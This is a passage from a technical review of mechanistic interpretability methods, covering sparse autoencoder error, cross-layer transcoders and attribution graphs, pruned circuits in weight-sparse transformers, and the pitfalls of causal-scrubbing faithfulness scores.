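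It also assumes the absent features are easy to read off linearly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) describes a case where this assumption fails. If two rarely active features share one dimension, a decoder with a ReLU can recover both almost perfectly, but every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. Some absent features could therefore end up in the nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues acknowledged that, for this reason, their estimate of introduced error is an upper limit.

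### Why larger dictionaries may not close the gap

In the middle layers that the researchers studied most closely, the linear error shrank as dictionaries grew, while the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant when the number of active latents was held fixed. Suppose a small dictionary leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, half of it linear. If a larger one cuts the linear part from 15% to 5% but leaves the nonlinear part at 15%, the total falls to 20%. A linear map can then predict only a quarter of the error, down from half, even though the larger autoencoder reconstructs more accurately.

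If the pattern continues, no dictionary with that many active latents will reduce the total error below its nonlinear part. The curve that Engels and colleagues fitted to the total error levels off above the nonlinear part, which suggests that some linear error would also remain. The formula that OpenAI's researchers fitted to their GPT-4 autoencoders has a similar lower limit.

The nonlinear error on each token also changed little as the autoencoders grew, and large autoencoders had most trouble with the same tokens as small ones. In other layers, the nonlinear error fell somewhat as the dictionary grew, though this result comes from only a few autoencoders. Allowing more active latents also reduced this error, so the limit applies to adding latents without letting more of them be active.

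To see whether the nonlinear part contains undiscovered features, the researchers trained a new autoencoder on each part of the error. The one for the nonlinear error explained about 41% of the variance, compared with 46% for the linear error, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable in an automated test. These differences are modest, and the share of variance explained suggests that the nonlinear error is not pure noise.

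When the researchers added either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error back to the reconstruction, the model's loss fell roughly in proportion to the size of that part. The nonlinear error therefore raised the loss about as much for its size as the linear error did.

The researchers also kept a dictionary fixed and replaced its encoder with a slower search for a good combination of latents. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but barely changed the nonlinear part. Poor estimates of the latents' strengths are probably not the main source of nonlinear error, since a better search should then have reduced it more. Wrong directions in the dictionary could still be a source.

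### Wrong dictionaries that reconstruct better

A sparse autoencoder can learn the wrong directions because those directions reduce its reconstruction error. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed this with artificial activations made from 50 known features, all at right angles to one another. On average, 11 features were present at a time, and some tended to appear together.

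They trained autoencoders that allowed 5, 11 or 18 active latents on average. With 11, the autoencoder learned every feature exactly. With 18, many latents were right, but others mixed features together. With 5, every latent mixed features to some degree.

The researchers then compared this last dictionary with the correct one, limiting both to 5 active latents. The wrong dictionary had a mean squared error of 2.73, and the correct one had 4.88. Training to minimise the error therefore moves the autoencoder away from the correct dictionary. With only one or two active latents, the learned dictionaries explained more than twice as much variance as the correct one.

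For example, suppose features A and B have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and always have a strength of 1 when present. Both are present on 40% of inputs, only A on 10%, only B on 10%, and neither on 40%. The autoencoder has two latents but can use only one at a time.

| Input | Share of inputs | Squared error, latents for A and B | Squared error, latents for A and a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both present | 40% | 1 | 0 |
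| Only A | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Only B | 10% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.40 | 0.05 |

The mixed latent points halfway between A and B, so on its own it perfectly reproduces the common case where both features are present. With only one latent active, the correct dictionary has to leave one of them out. The wrong dictionary has an eighth of the correct one's error, although it has no latent for B. If both latents could be active together, the correct dictionary would have no error. The wrong one would still have some when only B was present, because reproducing B alone would take a negative amount of A, which the autoencoder doesn't allow.

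Nobody knows the true number of active features in a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated it indirectly. If latents are mixtures of features, even those that should be irrelevant to an input will tend to align with it. In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, this alignment was lowest with 200 to 250 active latents. Performance on more than 100 classification tasks peaked in the same range. Many published autoencoders allow fewer than 100 active latents, often fewer than 50.

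Engels and colleagues' main scaling results came from autoencoders with about 60 active latents, on a different layer of a larger Gemma model. If 60 is too few there as well, part of their nonlinear error may come from mixed latents that a larger dictionary would not correct, though neither team tested this.

### Evidence for missing features

The linear error shrinks as dictionaries grow, so missing features are its most straightforward explanation. Many of the London boroughs that Claude 3 Sonnet could name also had no latents, which supports this explanation. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) shows mathematically that even the best possible dictionary can leave out a feature if that feature varies widely while every latent is inactive. When autoencoders trained on web text were tested on computer code, the clearest violations of the paper's conditions came from features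 that respond to whitespace, which matters more in code than in ordinary writing. The problem appeared in autoencoders of several sizes, so the choice of training text, as well as dictionary size, affects what is missing.

Some errors contain information that a model needs for a particular task. *What is the functional role of SAE errors?*, a preliminary study, examines how Gemma 2 2B chooses verb forms after phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate". Mean-ablating the errors at the last word in nearly every layer reduced faithfulness to 0.13, on a scale where the full model scores 1. Restoring 25 latents in layers 18 and 19 raised it to between 0.75 and 0.85, which suggests that the model uses information in the errors to compute those latents.

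Inserting errors from a sentence that needs the other verb form pushed the model towards that form. This is hard to explain unless the errors carry information about the subject, even if removing them put the model into an unnatural state, as a commenter suggested it might have. The researchers did not separate linear from nonlinear error, so their results don't show which part carries the information.

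### Concepts that are not single directions

Some concepts may need more than one direction. A model may arrange the months in a circle, for example, with December next to January. Each latent has only one direction, so an autoencoder needs several to cover the circle. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) argues that the training objective rewards accurate reconstruction but not treating such a shape as a unit. The researchers recovered some shapes afterwards, including those for colours and temperature, by grouping latents that were active together. They considered this unreliable because some latents respond to several concepts and blur the groups.

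*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) argues that shapes like these don't contradict the idea that models build representations from single directions. From a dictionary of 131,072 latents, the researchers picked twelve related to months. The strengths of the latents in small sets like this one were enough to reproduce geometric structure without the latents' directions.

The two results are compatible. A set of latents can preserve a shape, but this takes several of the few latents allowed to be active at once. Position in the text is a more demanding example. Gurnee estimated that GPT-2 small uses about 20 dimensions to represent it, so an autoencoder might need 20 active latents for position alone, a third of the total if it allows 60. It could use fewer by reproducing position badly, which would add to the error. Neither 2026 paper measures how much of the error comes from concepts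 that need several latents.

### Evidence against the training objective

Choosing the right number of active latents doesn't always let an autoencoder recover the true features, though the toy model with 50 features might suggest it does. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four designs on data created from 3,200 known features, with the autoencoders set to match the data. Three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, and one of these, BatchTopK, found only 3. The fourth, TopK, found 99.9%. But when some features were more common than others, as they are in language, TopK found 43% and the other designs 7% to 9%.

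Longer training may help even after the reconstruction error stops improving. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2026) reports on autoencoders for a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. The reconstruction error stopped improving after about 20 passes through the data, but the dictionaries from separate training runs kept becoming more alike for over 1,000 passes.

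In language models, a single direction can hide both the size of the error and flaws in the dictionary. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied ten models in which a few extremely large values put 70% to 99.9% of the variance in a middle layer along one direction. An autoencoder can score well by reproducing that direction and little else:

unexplained share of the rest ≈ total unexplained share / (1 − dominant direction's share)

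In GPT-2, the dominant direction holds 97% of the variance. The autoencoder leaves only 0.4% of the total variance unexplained, but that is about 13% of the 3% outside the dominant direction. In Qwen 2.5 7B, an autoencoder that explains 99.96% of the total variance misses 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

The objective also doesn't determine a unique dictionary. An activation of (10, 0) could come from one latent with direction (1, 0) and a strength of 10, or from two latents with directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each with a strength of 6.25, because their second components cancel. TopK doesn't favor the single latent, since both versions reconstruct the activation exactly within the limit on active latents. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 latents whose removal did the most damage had no match in a second training run.

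Delisle and Tan then added a small penalty on the strengths, which total 10 in the first version and 12.5 in the second. The share of the 50 most important latents that recurred in other runs rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while the reconstruction error changed by less than 1%. The error therefore gave almost no indication of which dictionary was more reproducible.

They also tried removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In Qwen, this cut the error in the remaining directions by about a third, from 33% of their variance to about 22%. In the other models they tested, the reduction was only 0.8% to 4.9%, so most of the error in those models must have another source.

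## Substitute models: the same output by a different mechanism

A sparse autoencoder shows what a model represents at one point in the network, but not how the next layer transforms it. To trace this, researchers train transcoders, sparse networks that predict a layer's output from its input, and run them in the layer's place. The risk, which autoencoders don't have, is that a transcoder can produce the right output by steps that the original layer doesn't take.

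### From describing activations to replacing layers

Suppose an autoencoder has a latent for Texas before an MLP layer, and another has a latent for Austin after it. To learn whether the first activates the second, a researcher would have to follow the signal through thousands of neurons, and each neuron's effect depends on everything else that reaches it. A transcoder avoids this by computing

f = ReLU(Ex + c)

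ŷ = Df + b

where x is the layer's input and ŷ is a prediction of its output. The equations are much like an autoencoder's, but training compares ŷ with the layer's output instead of with x. Each latent adds a fixed direction, multiplied by the latent's strength, to the running sum. If researchers also hold the attention patterns and normalisation fixed, the effect of one latent on the input to a later one is

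effect = strength of the earlier latent × a fixed weight

They can then follow these effects from latent to latent and draw the result as a diagram.

Transcoders, like autoencoders, leave a reconstruction error that the diagram has to account for. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) had dealt with this problem in diagrams made from autoencoder latents by adding an error node for the error at each point. These nodes keep the model's behavior exactly the same, but nobody can interpret them.

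Marks and colleagues used the method to study how two small models choose between "has" and "have" after phrases such as "The girls that the teacher sees". About 100 nodes accounted for most of Pythia-70M's performance, and about 500 for most of Gemma 2 2B's. With neurons as the nodes, accounting for even half the performance took about 1,500 nodes in Pythia-70M and 50,000 in Gemma 2 2B. This comparison overstates the latents' advantage, because each error node counts as one node but contains a whole activation's worth of unexplained numbers. Removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely reduced performance.

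The circuits the researchers interpreted by hand were even smaller, with 86 nodes for Pythia and 223 for Gemma, to keep the labelling manageable. Each had a faithfulness of only 0.21, where the full model scores 1, so the diagrams covered about a fifth of the behaviour.

### Anthropic's attribution graphs

In March 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the approach to all of a model's MLP layers at once. They used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each latent reads from one layer but can write to the output of that layer and every later one. The predicted output of layer 3, for example, is

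ŷ₃ = D₁→₃ f₁ + D₂→₃ f₂ + D₃→₃ f₃

where f₁ holds the strengths of the latents that read at layer 1, and D₁→₃ holds the directions they write at layer 3. The largest version had 30 million latents and stood in for the MLP layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Another, with 10 million, did the same for an 18-layer research model.

When the smaller substitute replaced every MLP layer, it chose the same next token as the research model on 50% of test prompts. The prompts were moderately hard ones that the research model answered correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Errors also build up because each layer of the substitute receives the slightly wrong output of the layers before it.

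To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore corrected the substitute model by adding error nodes at each layer and position and copying the attention patterns from the original model's run. The corrected version gives exactly the original's output on that prompt however poor the transcoder is, so the match isn't evidence that the explanation is right. An attribution graph is a diagram of how the latents, error nodes and words of the prompt combine in this corrected version.

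The researchers used two scores to measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes:

- **Replacement score:** the share of the influence on the output that runs all the way from the words of the prompt through latents, without starting at an error node.
- **Completeness score:** the share of each node's input that doesn't come from error nodes, averaged over the graph, with more weight on nodes that influence the output more.

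Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from latents and 20% from error nodes, and those latents get 80% of their input from the prompt and 20% from error nodes. The completeness score is 80%, but the replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, because errors enter at both steps.

These invented figures are close to real ones. For a graph of how the research model completes "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone", the completeness score was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61. With an ordinary transcoder at each layer, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37. Ordinary transcoders tend to produce longer chains of latents, which gives errors more chances to enter. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which describes open-source software for making such graphs, reports scores of about 0.95 for completeness and 0.8 for replacement on GPT-2 and a small Llama model. The transcoders explained only 70% to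 80% of the variance in the activations, however.

Both scores measure how much of the substitute model's computation runs through latents that a researcher could try to label, but not whether the original model computes its answer in the same way.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In its introductory example, the model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might first derive Texas from Dallas and then Austin from Texas, or it might have memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin.

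In the graph, latents for Dallas activated latents for Texas, while latents for "capital" activated latents that promote naming a capital. These two paths met at latents that promote "Austin". The graph also contained direct connections from the Dallas latents to the Austin latents.

Lindsey and colleagues then tested the two-step route in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas latents, the Texas latents weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas latents and activated California latents from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

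*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that an attribution graph primarily explains the substitute model, and applies to the original only if the substitute is faithful. It adds that the Sacramento test is partly independent of the substitute, because the original model gave the answer. A badly wrong graph would tend to predict effects that do not appear.

Some of the other confirmations are weaker than they look. The researchers in these experiments fix the MLP outputs up to a chosen layer, so the direct effect of one latent on another before that layer is certain to match the graph. Only the knock-on effects and the final answer can show that the graph is wrong. The researchers also had to set latents to negative multiples of their original strength to change the answer, and Ameisen and colleagues suspected this was because the interventions captured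 the mechanisms incompletely.

They ran broader tests on the research model. Over 20 prompts, one latent's influence on another in the graph had a correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first latent in the original model. They also disturbed the corrected substitute and the original in the same way. One layer later, the resulting changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Larger dictionaries did slightly worse on this test, even though they reconstructed the activations better.

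### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from that quarter, and they wrote that even in these cases their findings "only capture a small fraction of the mechanisms of the model".

The largest omission is attention. The graphs take the original model's attention patterns as given, so they show what information moved between words but not why. For the passage about "Aunt Sally" discussed earlier, the graph showed only that the model predicted "Sally" because "Sally" had appeared before. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledged that older methods had explained more, and Anthropic later tried to fill this gap with a study of attention. On a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter beside 1945,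 but not to anything that identified 1945 as the right year.

The graphs also leave out inactive latents, which can matter. Claude 3.5 Haiku has latents that promote saying it can't answer, and familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model makes up an answer, a researcher needs to know why those latents were inactive. In another case, a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled capitals and letters. Nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had led the model to refuse.

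Anthropic repeated the main limits in its publicity. Its public summary of the two papers says that the method "only captures a fraction of the total computation" even on short, simple prompts, and its *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says that the graphs "(partially) reveal" a model's steps. Others were less careful. Thompson's article for a general audience, *What If Your AI Thinks Like a Brain?* (2025), introduces the research as opening AI's "black box". Lange and colleagues write in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) that researchers, too, often treat the graphs as reliable descriptions of what a model is doing.

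### A transcoder that memorised what the model did not

Error nodes record where a substitute model's output is wrong, so they can't reveal a case where it produces the right output by a different mechanism. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) constructed such a case from a very simple computation.

The original network takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values. It does this with two neurons for each number:

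yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

In the training data, each number is either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learned almost exactly the right latents, one for the positive and one for the negative side of each number.

Olah then made one data point appear repeatedly:

p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …)

When p made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an extra latent:

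contribution to y = p × ReLU(λ(p · x) − b)

Here λ and b are learned numbers, and p · x is the sum of the first three inputs. This latent detects p and outputs p, which is correct because the absolute value of 1 is 1. The latents for the three separate numbers shifted so that they no longer responded to p. But the original network has nothing that detects p, and it processes p like any other input.

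The sparsity penalty can favour memorising a repeated input p. The correct mechanism needs three active latents to handle p, while the memorising latent can do it alone. If p is common enough, the lower penalty outweighs the disadvantage of having a latent that is useless on other inputs. When Olah varied both the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty, memorisation depended on the product of the two.

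Suppose λ is 1 and b is 2. On p, the latent's strength is 3 − 2 = 1, so the first three outputs are (1, 1, 1), which is correct. If the first input is lowered to 0.9, the original network returns (0.9, 1, 1). The latent's strength falls to 0.9, so if the other latents stay silent, the transcoder returns (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). The results differ because all three of the transcoder's outputs depend on the total of the inputs, while each output of the original network depends only on its own input.

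A Jacobian records this kind of dependence. It is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. For the first three numbers at p, the two Jacobians in this example are:

| | Original: x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Transcoder: x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| y₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| y₃ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Olah's proposed remedy was to train the transcoder to match the original's Jacobian as well as its output, by adding a penalty:

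‖J_original − J_transcoder‖²

The penalty is the sum of the squared differences between the two tables. In the example it is 6, because six entries are 1 instead of 0. Calculating full Jacobians for a large model would take a great deal of computation, but multiplying both by random vectors and comparing the results gives an estimate with much less. In the toy model, the penalty eliminated the memorising latent, though the latents for the three repeated inputs remained slightly wrong.

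Olah asked readers to treat the results "like those of a colleague sharing some thoughts" at a lab meeting, and pointed out several problems. A transcoder could artificially improve its match to the model's Jacobian by adding latents that have large weights but are barely active, which would change its own Jacobian with little loss of sparsity. A perfect match between the Jacobians might also be undesirable. If a model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other features, its Jacobian will contain traces of those other features, which a clean explanation should leave out. Real models also memorise some of their training data, and a memorising latent would be correct in those cases.

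Transcoders may also diverge less in practice, because each one has to match the original model's activations after a single step, which leaves few other ways to compute them. Olah compared this to requiring two sorting programs to have the same memory contents after every operation, which would probably make them the same program. The toy transcoder diverged despite this constraint, and a cross-layer transcoder is less constrained because its latents can write directly to much later layers.

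### Skipped steps in cross-layer transcoders

Lange and colleagues showed what this freedom allows. They built a two-layer network by hand to compute

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first layer works out the two XORs, and the second checks whether both are true. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly on all 16 possible inputs, but with enough sparsity pressure it used no latents in the second layer. Latents in the first layer recognised whole combinations of inputs and wrote the final answer directly, like a lookup table. An attribution graph of this substitute would show one step where the network takes two. Ordinary transcoders, trained separately for each layer, recovered both steps.

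The penalty again favours the wrong mechanism. Anthropic's version depends on the combined length of all the directions a latent writes. A latent that writes equally strongly to four layers has only twice the combined length of one that writes to a single layer, so extending an early latent can add less to the penalty than activating new ones later.

Ameisen and colleagues noticed a possible case of this in their research model. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforcing each other over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder merged the repeated Copenhagen latents into the first layer, which made the graph easier to read but hid this interaction.

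Lange and colleagues also compared the two methods on Gemma 2 2B as it recited the MIT software licence. The ordinary transcoders showed general latents for lists of present-tense verbs working alongside memorised text. Suppressing these latents changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on an invented licence. The cross-layer transcoder had no such latents, and its graph suggested pure memorisation. Nobody knows the model's true mechanism, so the comparison can't prove which graph is right. But because suppression also worked on new text, there is evidence that the verb latents correspond to something the model uses.

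### Comparing real transcoders with their layers

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) applied Olah's idea to published transcoders by comparing their Jacobians with those of the layers they replace. In a late layer of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was only about 0.3, where 1 would mean the two Jacobians were proportional.

Almost all of that similarity came from latents that each copy a single neuron, reading and writing in nearly the same directions as the neuron does. These latents alone matched the layer as well as the whole transcoder did, while the remaining latents scored about 0.05. Across 13 transcoders for models with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, copies of neurons made up a large share of the active latents in late layers, often more than half.

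The other latents were also less reproducible. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. When each transcoder had a million latents, about 22,000 of them had a close match in the other run, and roughly half of those were copies of neurons. The layer has 20,480 neurons if positive and negative activations count separately.

These results suggest that much of a transcoder's dictionary helps it predict the layer's output without reflecting how the layer computes it. The researchers found further support by keeping only the layer's most active neurons and training a simple linear correction for their combined output. This reconstructed the layer's output less accurately than a transcoder did, but disturbed the model's predictions less. Ameisen and colleagues found neurons worse than transcoders on both measures, but they did not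 add a correction.

The low similarity doesn't prove that the transcoders have the wrong mechanism. Olah had warned that a perfect match might be impossible or undesirable, and a small selection of the layer's own neurons, without the correction, scored only as well or somewhat better in late layers. Part of the shortfall may therefore come from using few components at a time. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared responses only to very small changes, and most of their work concerned ordinary transcoders. The transcoders also contained some concepts that individual neurons did not. For two-word phrases, the best transcoder latent responded most strongly to the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, while neurons almost never did. The researchers were unsure whether the model itself represents such phrases as units.

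*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) adds a "bridging" term to training to help the substitute's outputs work with the original model's later layers. Without it, reconstruction error stayed very low, but predictions diverged more when researchers swapped in the substitute, especially for the final layers. Comparing predictions after the swap is a stricter test than measuring reconstruction error, but two different mechanisms could still pass it.

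### Pruned circuits in weight-sparse transformers

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI wanted to avoid trained substitutes, warning that circuits built from them "may reflect the chosen abstractions in addition to the model's true mechanisms". They built transformers in which most weights are zero, whose neurons were meant to be readable without a substitute. But to isolate a circuit, they still had to prune the model, replacing it with a much smaller one.

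The researchers' pruning method learns which parts to keep and replaces the others with their average activations. It looks for the smallest circuit that reaches a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the correct answer a typical probability of about 86%. The circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models with similar overall performance. Removing everything outside a circuit preserved performance on its task, and removing the circuit severely harmed it, so the researchers called their circuits "necessary and sufficient". OpenAI's public summary, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*, uses pruned circuit size as its measure of interpretability.

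The best evidence that a circuit matches the full model comes from a task about closing nested lists in Python. The circuit averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text and treats a high enough average as a sign of a nested list. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05. This led to the prediction that long lists would fool the model, and they did, even without pruning. But ordinary models of similar capability made the same mistake, so the mistake doesn't show that a model uses this particular circuit.

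Drori tested the pruning method more directly in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026). Drori trained new weight-sparse models on simple stories and confirmed that they usually had smaller circuits than ordinary models, and that the circuits looked interpretable. Comparing them with the unpruned models revealed several mismatches:

- **A nonsense task.** Pruning found a circuit that output "is" after male names and "when" after female names, with over 95% accuracy. It needed about 30 nodes, compared with around 10 for choosing "he" or "she".
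- **Missing attention.** In the original model, one head attended strongly to the name when choosing a pronoun. In the pruned circuit, the same head attended equally to every word, and worked only because the remaining parts ignored everything except names.
- **Changed roles.** One node responded to female names in the pruned circuit but to male names in the original. Another identified questions only after pruning.

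Drori pruned the model on sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", in which the two names have different genders. A circuit could choose the right pronoun by reading the first name, or by reading the second and choosing the opposite pronoun. The original model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it can't have relied on the second method. But of the 77 pruning runs that reached the target loss, many produced circuits that were almost always wrong on same-gender sentences. As with the rival explanations of group multiplication, good performance on the test data was not enough to identify the mechanism.

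Normalisation may be part of the reason. As with self-repair, removing parts of the model makes the final normalisation step amplify whatever remains, so a few weak signals can determine the answer. Keeping the original normalisation scale made the circuits much larger. It also made them better at handling two names of the same gender in one model, but worse in another.

Drori didn't test OpenAI's models, and used zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits than OpenAI's mean ablation. Drori later suggested that mean ablation might have produced more faithful circuits, though they would have had about 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing a pronoun. The results are evidence against the pruning method and against judging circuits only by their size and loss, but they are weak evidence on whether training models with sparse weights is a good idea. Separately, OpenAI's uneven causal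 scrubbing results give reason to doubt that its circuits fully match the models they came from.

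## What loss recovered shows and what it leaves out

Redwood Research itself warned that loss recovered is "not very meaningful as a fraction", and the balanced parentheses results are consistent with that warning because the score depended heavily on the reference loss. But researchers who agree on the reference can still disagree about what a score shows, because it reduces everything an explanation gets right or wrong to a change in average loss.

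### Errors that cancel

If the swaps in causal scrubbing make a model worse on some inputs and better on others, the average loss may not change. A false explanation can then score 100%. Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, demonstrated this with small artificial programs they had written themselves, so they knew which explanations were true.

One program takes a list of four numbers. The first three are digits from 0 to 9, and the last is either 1 or −1. The correct answer is the sum of all four, but the program always gives an answer that is 2 too high. The false explanation is that the program ignores the last number. Scrubbing may therefore replace that number with the last number from another input, which leads to four equally common cases:

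| Last number | Replacement | Original error | Error after scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| −1 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Average | | 2 | 2 |

Shuffling the labels gives an average error of 6, so the false explanation scores (6 − 2) / (6 − 2), or 100%. But scrubbing changed the program's answer on half of the inputs.

A model can improve on some inputs only if it was already making errors, so Scheurer and colleagues advised particular caution with models that perform badly. The parentheses network had a loss of 0.0003, which left almost no room for improvement, so cancellation can't have inflated its scores much. The danger is greater with language models, which always have a substantial loss on ordinary text.

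In a simpler test, the score worked as intended. Scheurer and colleagues took a program that adds four digits one after another and tested an explanation for each of the 24 possible orders. Swapping the first two digits made no difference, because their sum is the same either way. Explanations that got more of the steps wrong had higher losses.

A reader of Redwood's results proposed another example. Suppose a network has learned to output sin(x) almost perfectly, but researchers test it on unusual data for which the correct answer is always 0. Over a full cycle, sin(x) and cos(x) have the same average squared error, ½. An explanation that replaced sin(x) with cos(x) would therefore recover 100% of the loss, even though it would change the output at x = 0 from 0 to 1.

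One of the causal scrubbing researchers replied that the right measure depends on the question. The squared error on these data measures how badly the network does, and cos(x) does exactly as badly. Someone who wants to know why the network outputs sin(x) should measure the distance from sin(x) instead. The reader answered that nobody would know to look for sin(x) in a large network, and suggested always comparing the scrubbed output with the original.

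### Stricter comparisons

The simplest way to prevent cancellation between inputs is to compare losses input by input and average the absolute changes, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did for induction heads. In the addition example, the error changes by 2 on half the inputs, so the average absolute change is 1 instead of 0. This method can still miss two changes that offset each other on the same input.

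Comparing outputs directly, for example with the KL divergence, also detects changes that leave the loss the same. But an explanation can match every output and still be incomplete. Suppose a network has three parts that together compute

f(x) = sin(x) + sin(x) − sin(x)

When two parts of a model cancel each other, an explanation that mentions only the remaining part gives the right output for every input but misses the other two. Something similar happens in GPT-2 small, where negative name mover heads work against the name mover heads.

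A harsher remedy is to let an adversary choose the swaps, as researchers at Redwood Research proposed after the parentheses experiments. In the addition example, always replacing the last number with 1 raises the average error to 3 and lowers the score to 75%. Redwood also suggested letting the adversary add detail to the explanation wherever this would change the result most. To pass, an explanation would have to include every mechanism that matters. But looking only at the worst case gives less information about how wrong the explanation is overall.

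### The case for the average

Redwood's researchers preferred average loss because some of what a model does is noise. Suppose a network stores two unrelated features in one neuron. Whenever it reads one, it also picks up a trace of the other, which adds a small error. An explanation that had to match every output would need to predict all these errors. Causal scrubbing lets researchers take the trace from another input instead. This changes individual outputs, but the average loss stays about the same because the errors are typically as large as before.

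Predicting these errors adds little if the aim is to learn why a model performs well and whether it will do so on new data. In the extreme case of an untrained network, the outputs follow from random starting weights, so an explanation that reproduced every output would be very long without describing anything the network had learned.

This defence works only if the errors are random. Redwood's researchers accepted that if a model does something to reduce the interference, the explanation has to include it. A discrepancy that looks like noise can also have a cause. Zhang and colleagues traced most of the mistakes missing from the names circuit to heads it had left out. It therefore makes sense to report a direct comparison of outputs alongside the average loss. One of the causal scrubbing researchers similarly warned that a circuit that does well on one measure and badly on all the others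 has probably been fitted to that measure.

### Equal outputs, different workings

Even without cancellation, a vague explanation can get a perfect score, as the three-number network showed. Scheurer and colleagues wrote a program that takes two numbers from 1 to 9, x₀ and x₁, and checks whether

1/x₀ < 1/x₁

They then tested the explanation that the program checks whether x₀ > x₁. For positive numbers, this check always agrees with the one the program actually performs, so none of the permitted swaps changed the result, and the explanation passed with a loss of zero. But the explanation leaves out the reciprocals, which are the only unusual thing about how the program works.

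The explanation is true as a claim about the program's answers, just as the claim that a network sorts a list is true whichever sorting algorithm the network uses. It becomes misleading if someone reads it as a list of the program's steps, which is easy to do when one algorithm seems obvious.

Causal scrubbing can distinguish between algorithms if the explanation specifies their steps. If researchers matched each step of one sorting algorithm to a part of the network, but the network used another algorithm, the swaps would damage its performance. One reader of the results concluded that the problem was mainly bookkeeping, and that researchers should always record which parts of the network each claim covers. For the reciprocal program, that record would show a single box between the inputs and the answer.

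Redwood's researchers designed the score to check only whether a given interpretation was faithful, not how specific it was. They allowed any rewriting of a model that preserves its outputs, even as a lookup table. Specificity therefore needs a separate measure. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* proposes scoring faithfulness and complexity separately, with the aim of finding the shortest description that accounts for the model. It acknowledges that the usual measures of complexity assume unlimited computing power, which makes them a poor guide to what people find simple.

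ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, combines accuracy and economy in one measure called surprise accounting. A result that had an even chance of turning out otherwise carries one bit of surprise. An explanation's total is the surprise in the facts it relies on plus any surprise that remains in the model's performance once those facts are given. ARC considers a model fully understood if this total is no higher than the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select the model. Vague explanations fail this test because they leave the performance surprising, and lookup tables contain too many separate facts to pass. Compact proofs also favour explanations that are both accurate and economical.

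ARC's smallest example is a network with 10 parameters that finds the smaller of two numbers and makes a mistake about once in 13,000 attempts. The explanation relies on three groups of facts:

- the signs of the 10 parameters and the sizes of 4 of them, which cost 14 bits
- 4 comparisons between quantities calculated from the parameters, which cost 4 bits
- 2 near-equalities, each accurate to about one part in 2¹¹, which cost 22 bits

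Given this explanation, almost nothing about the network's accuracy remains surprising, so the total surprise is about 40 bits. ARC thinks training plausibly supplied about as much optimisation, and is fairly comfortable calling this a full understanding.

### Philosophical work on faithfulness

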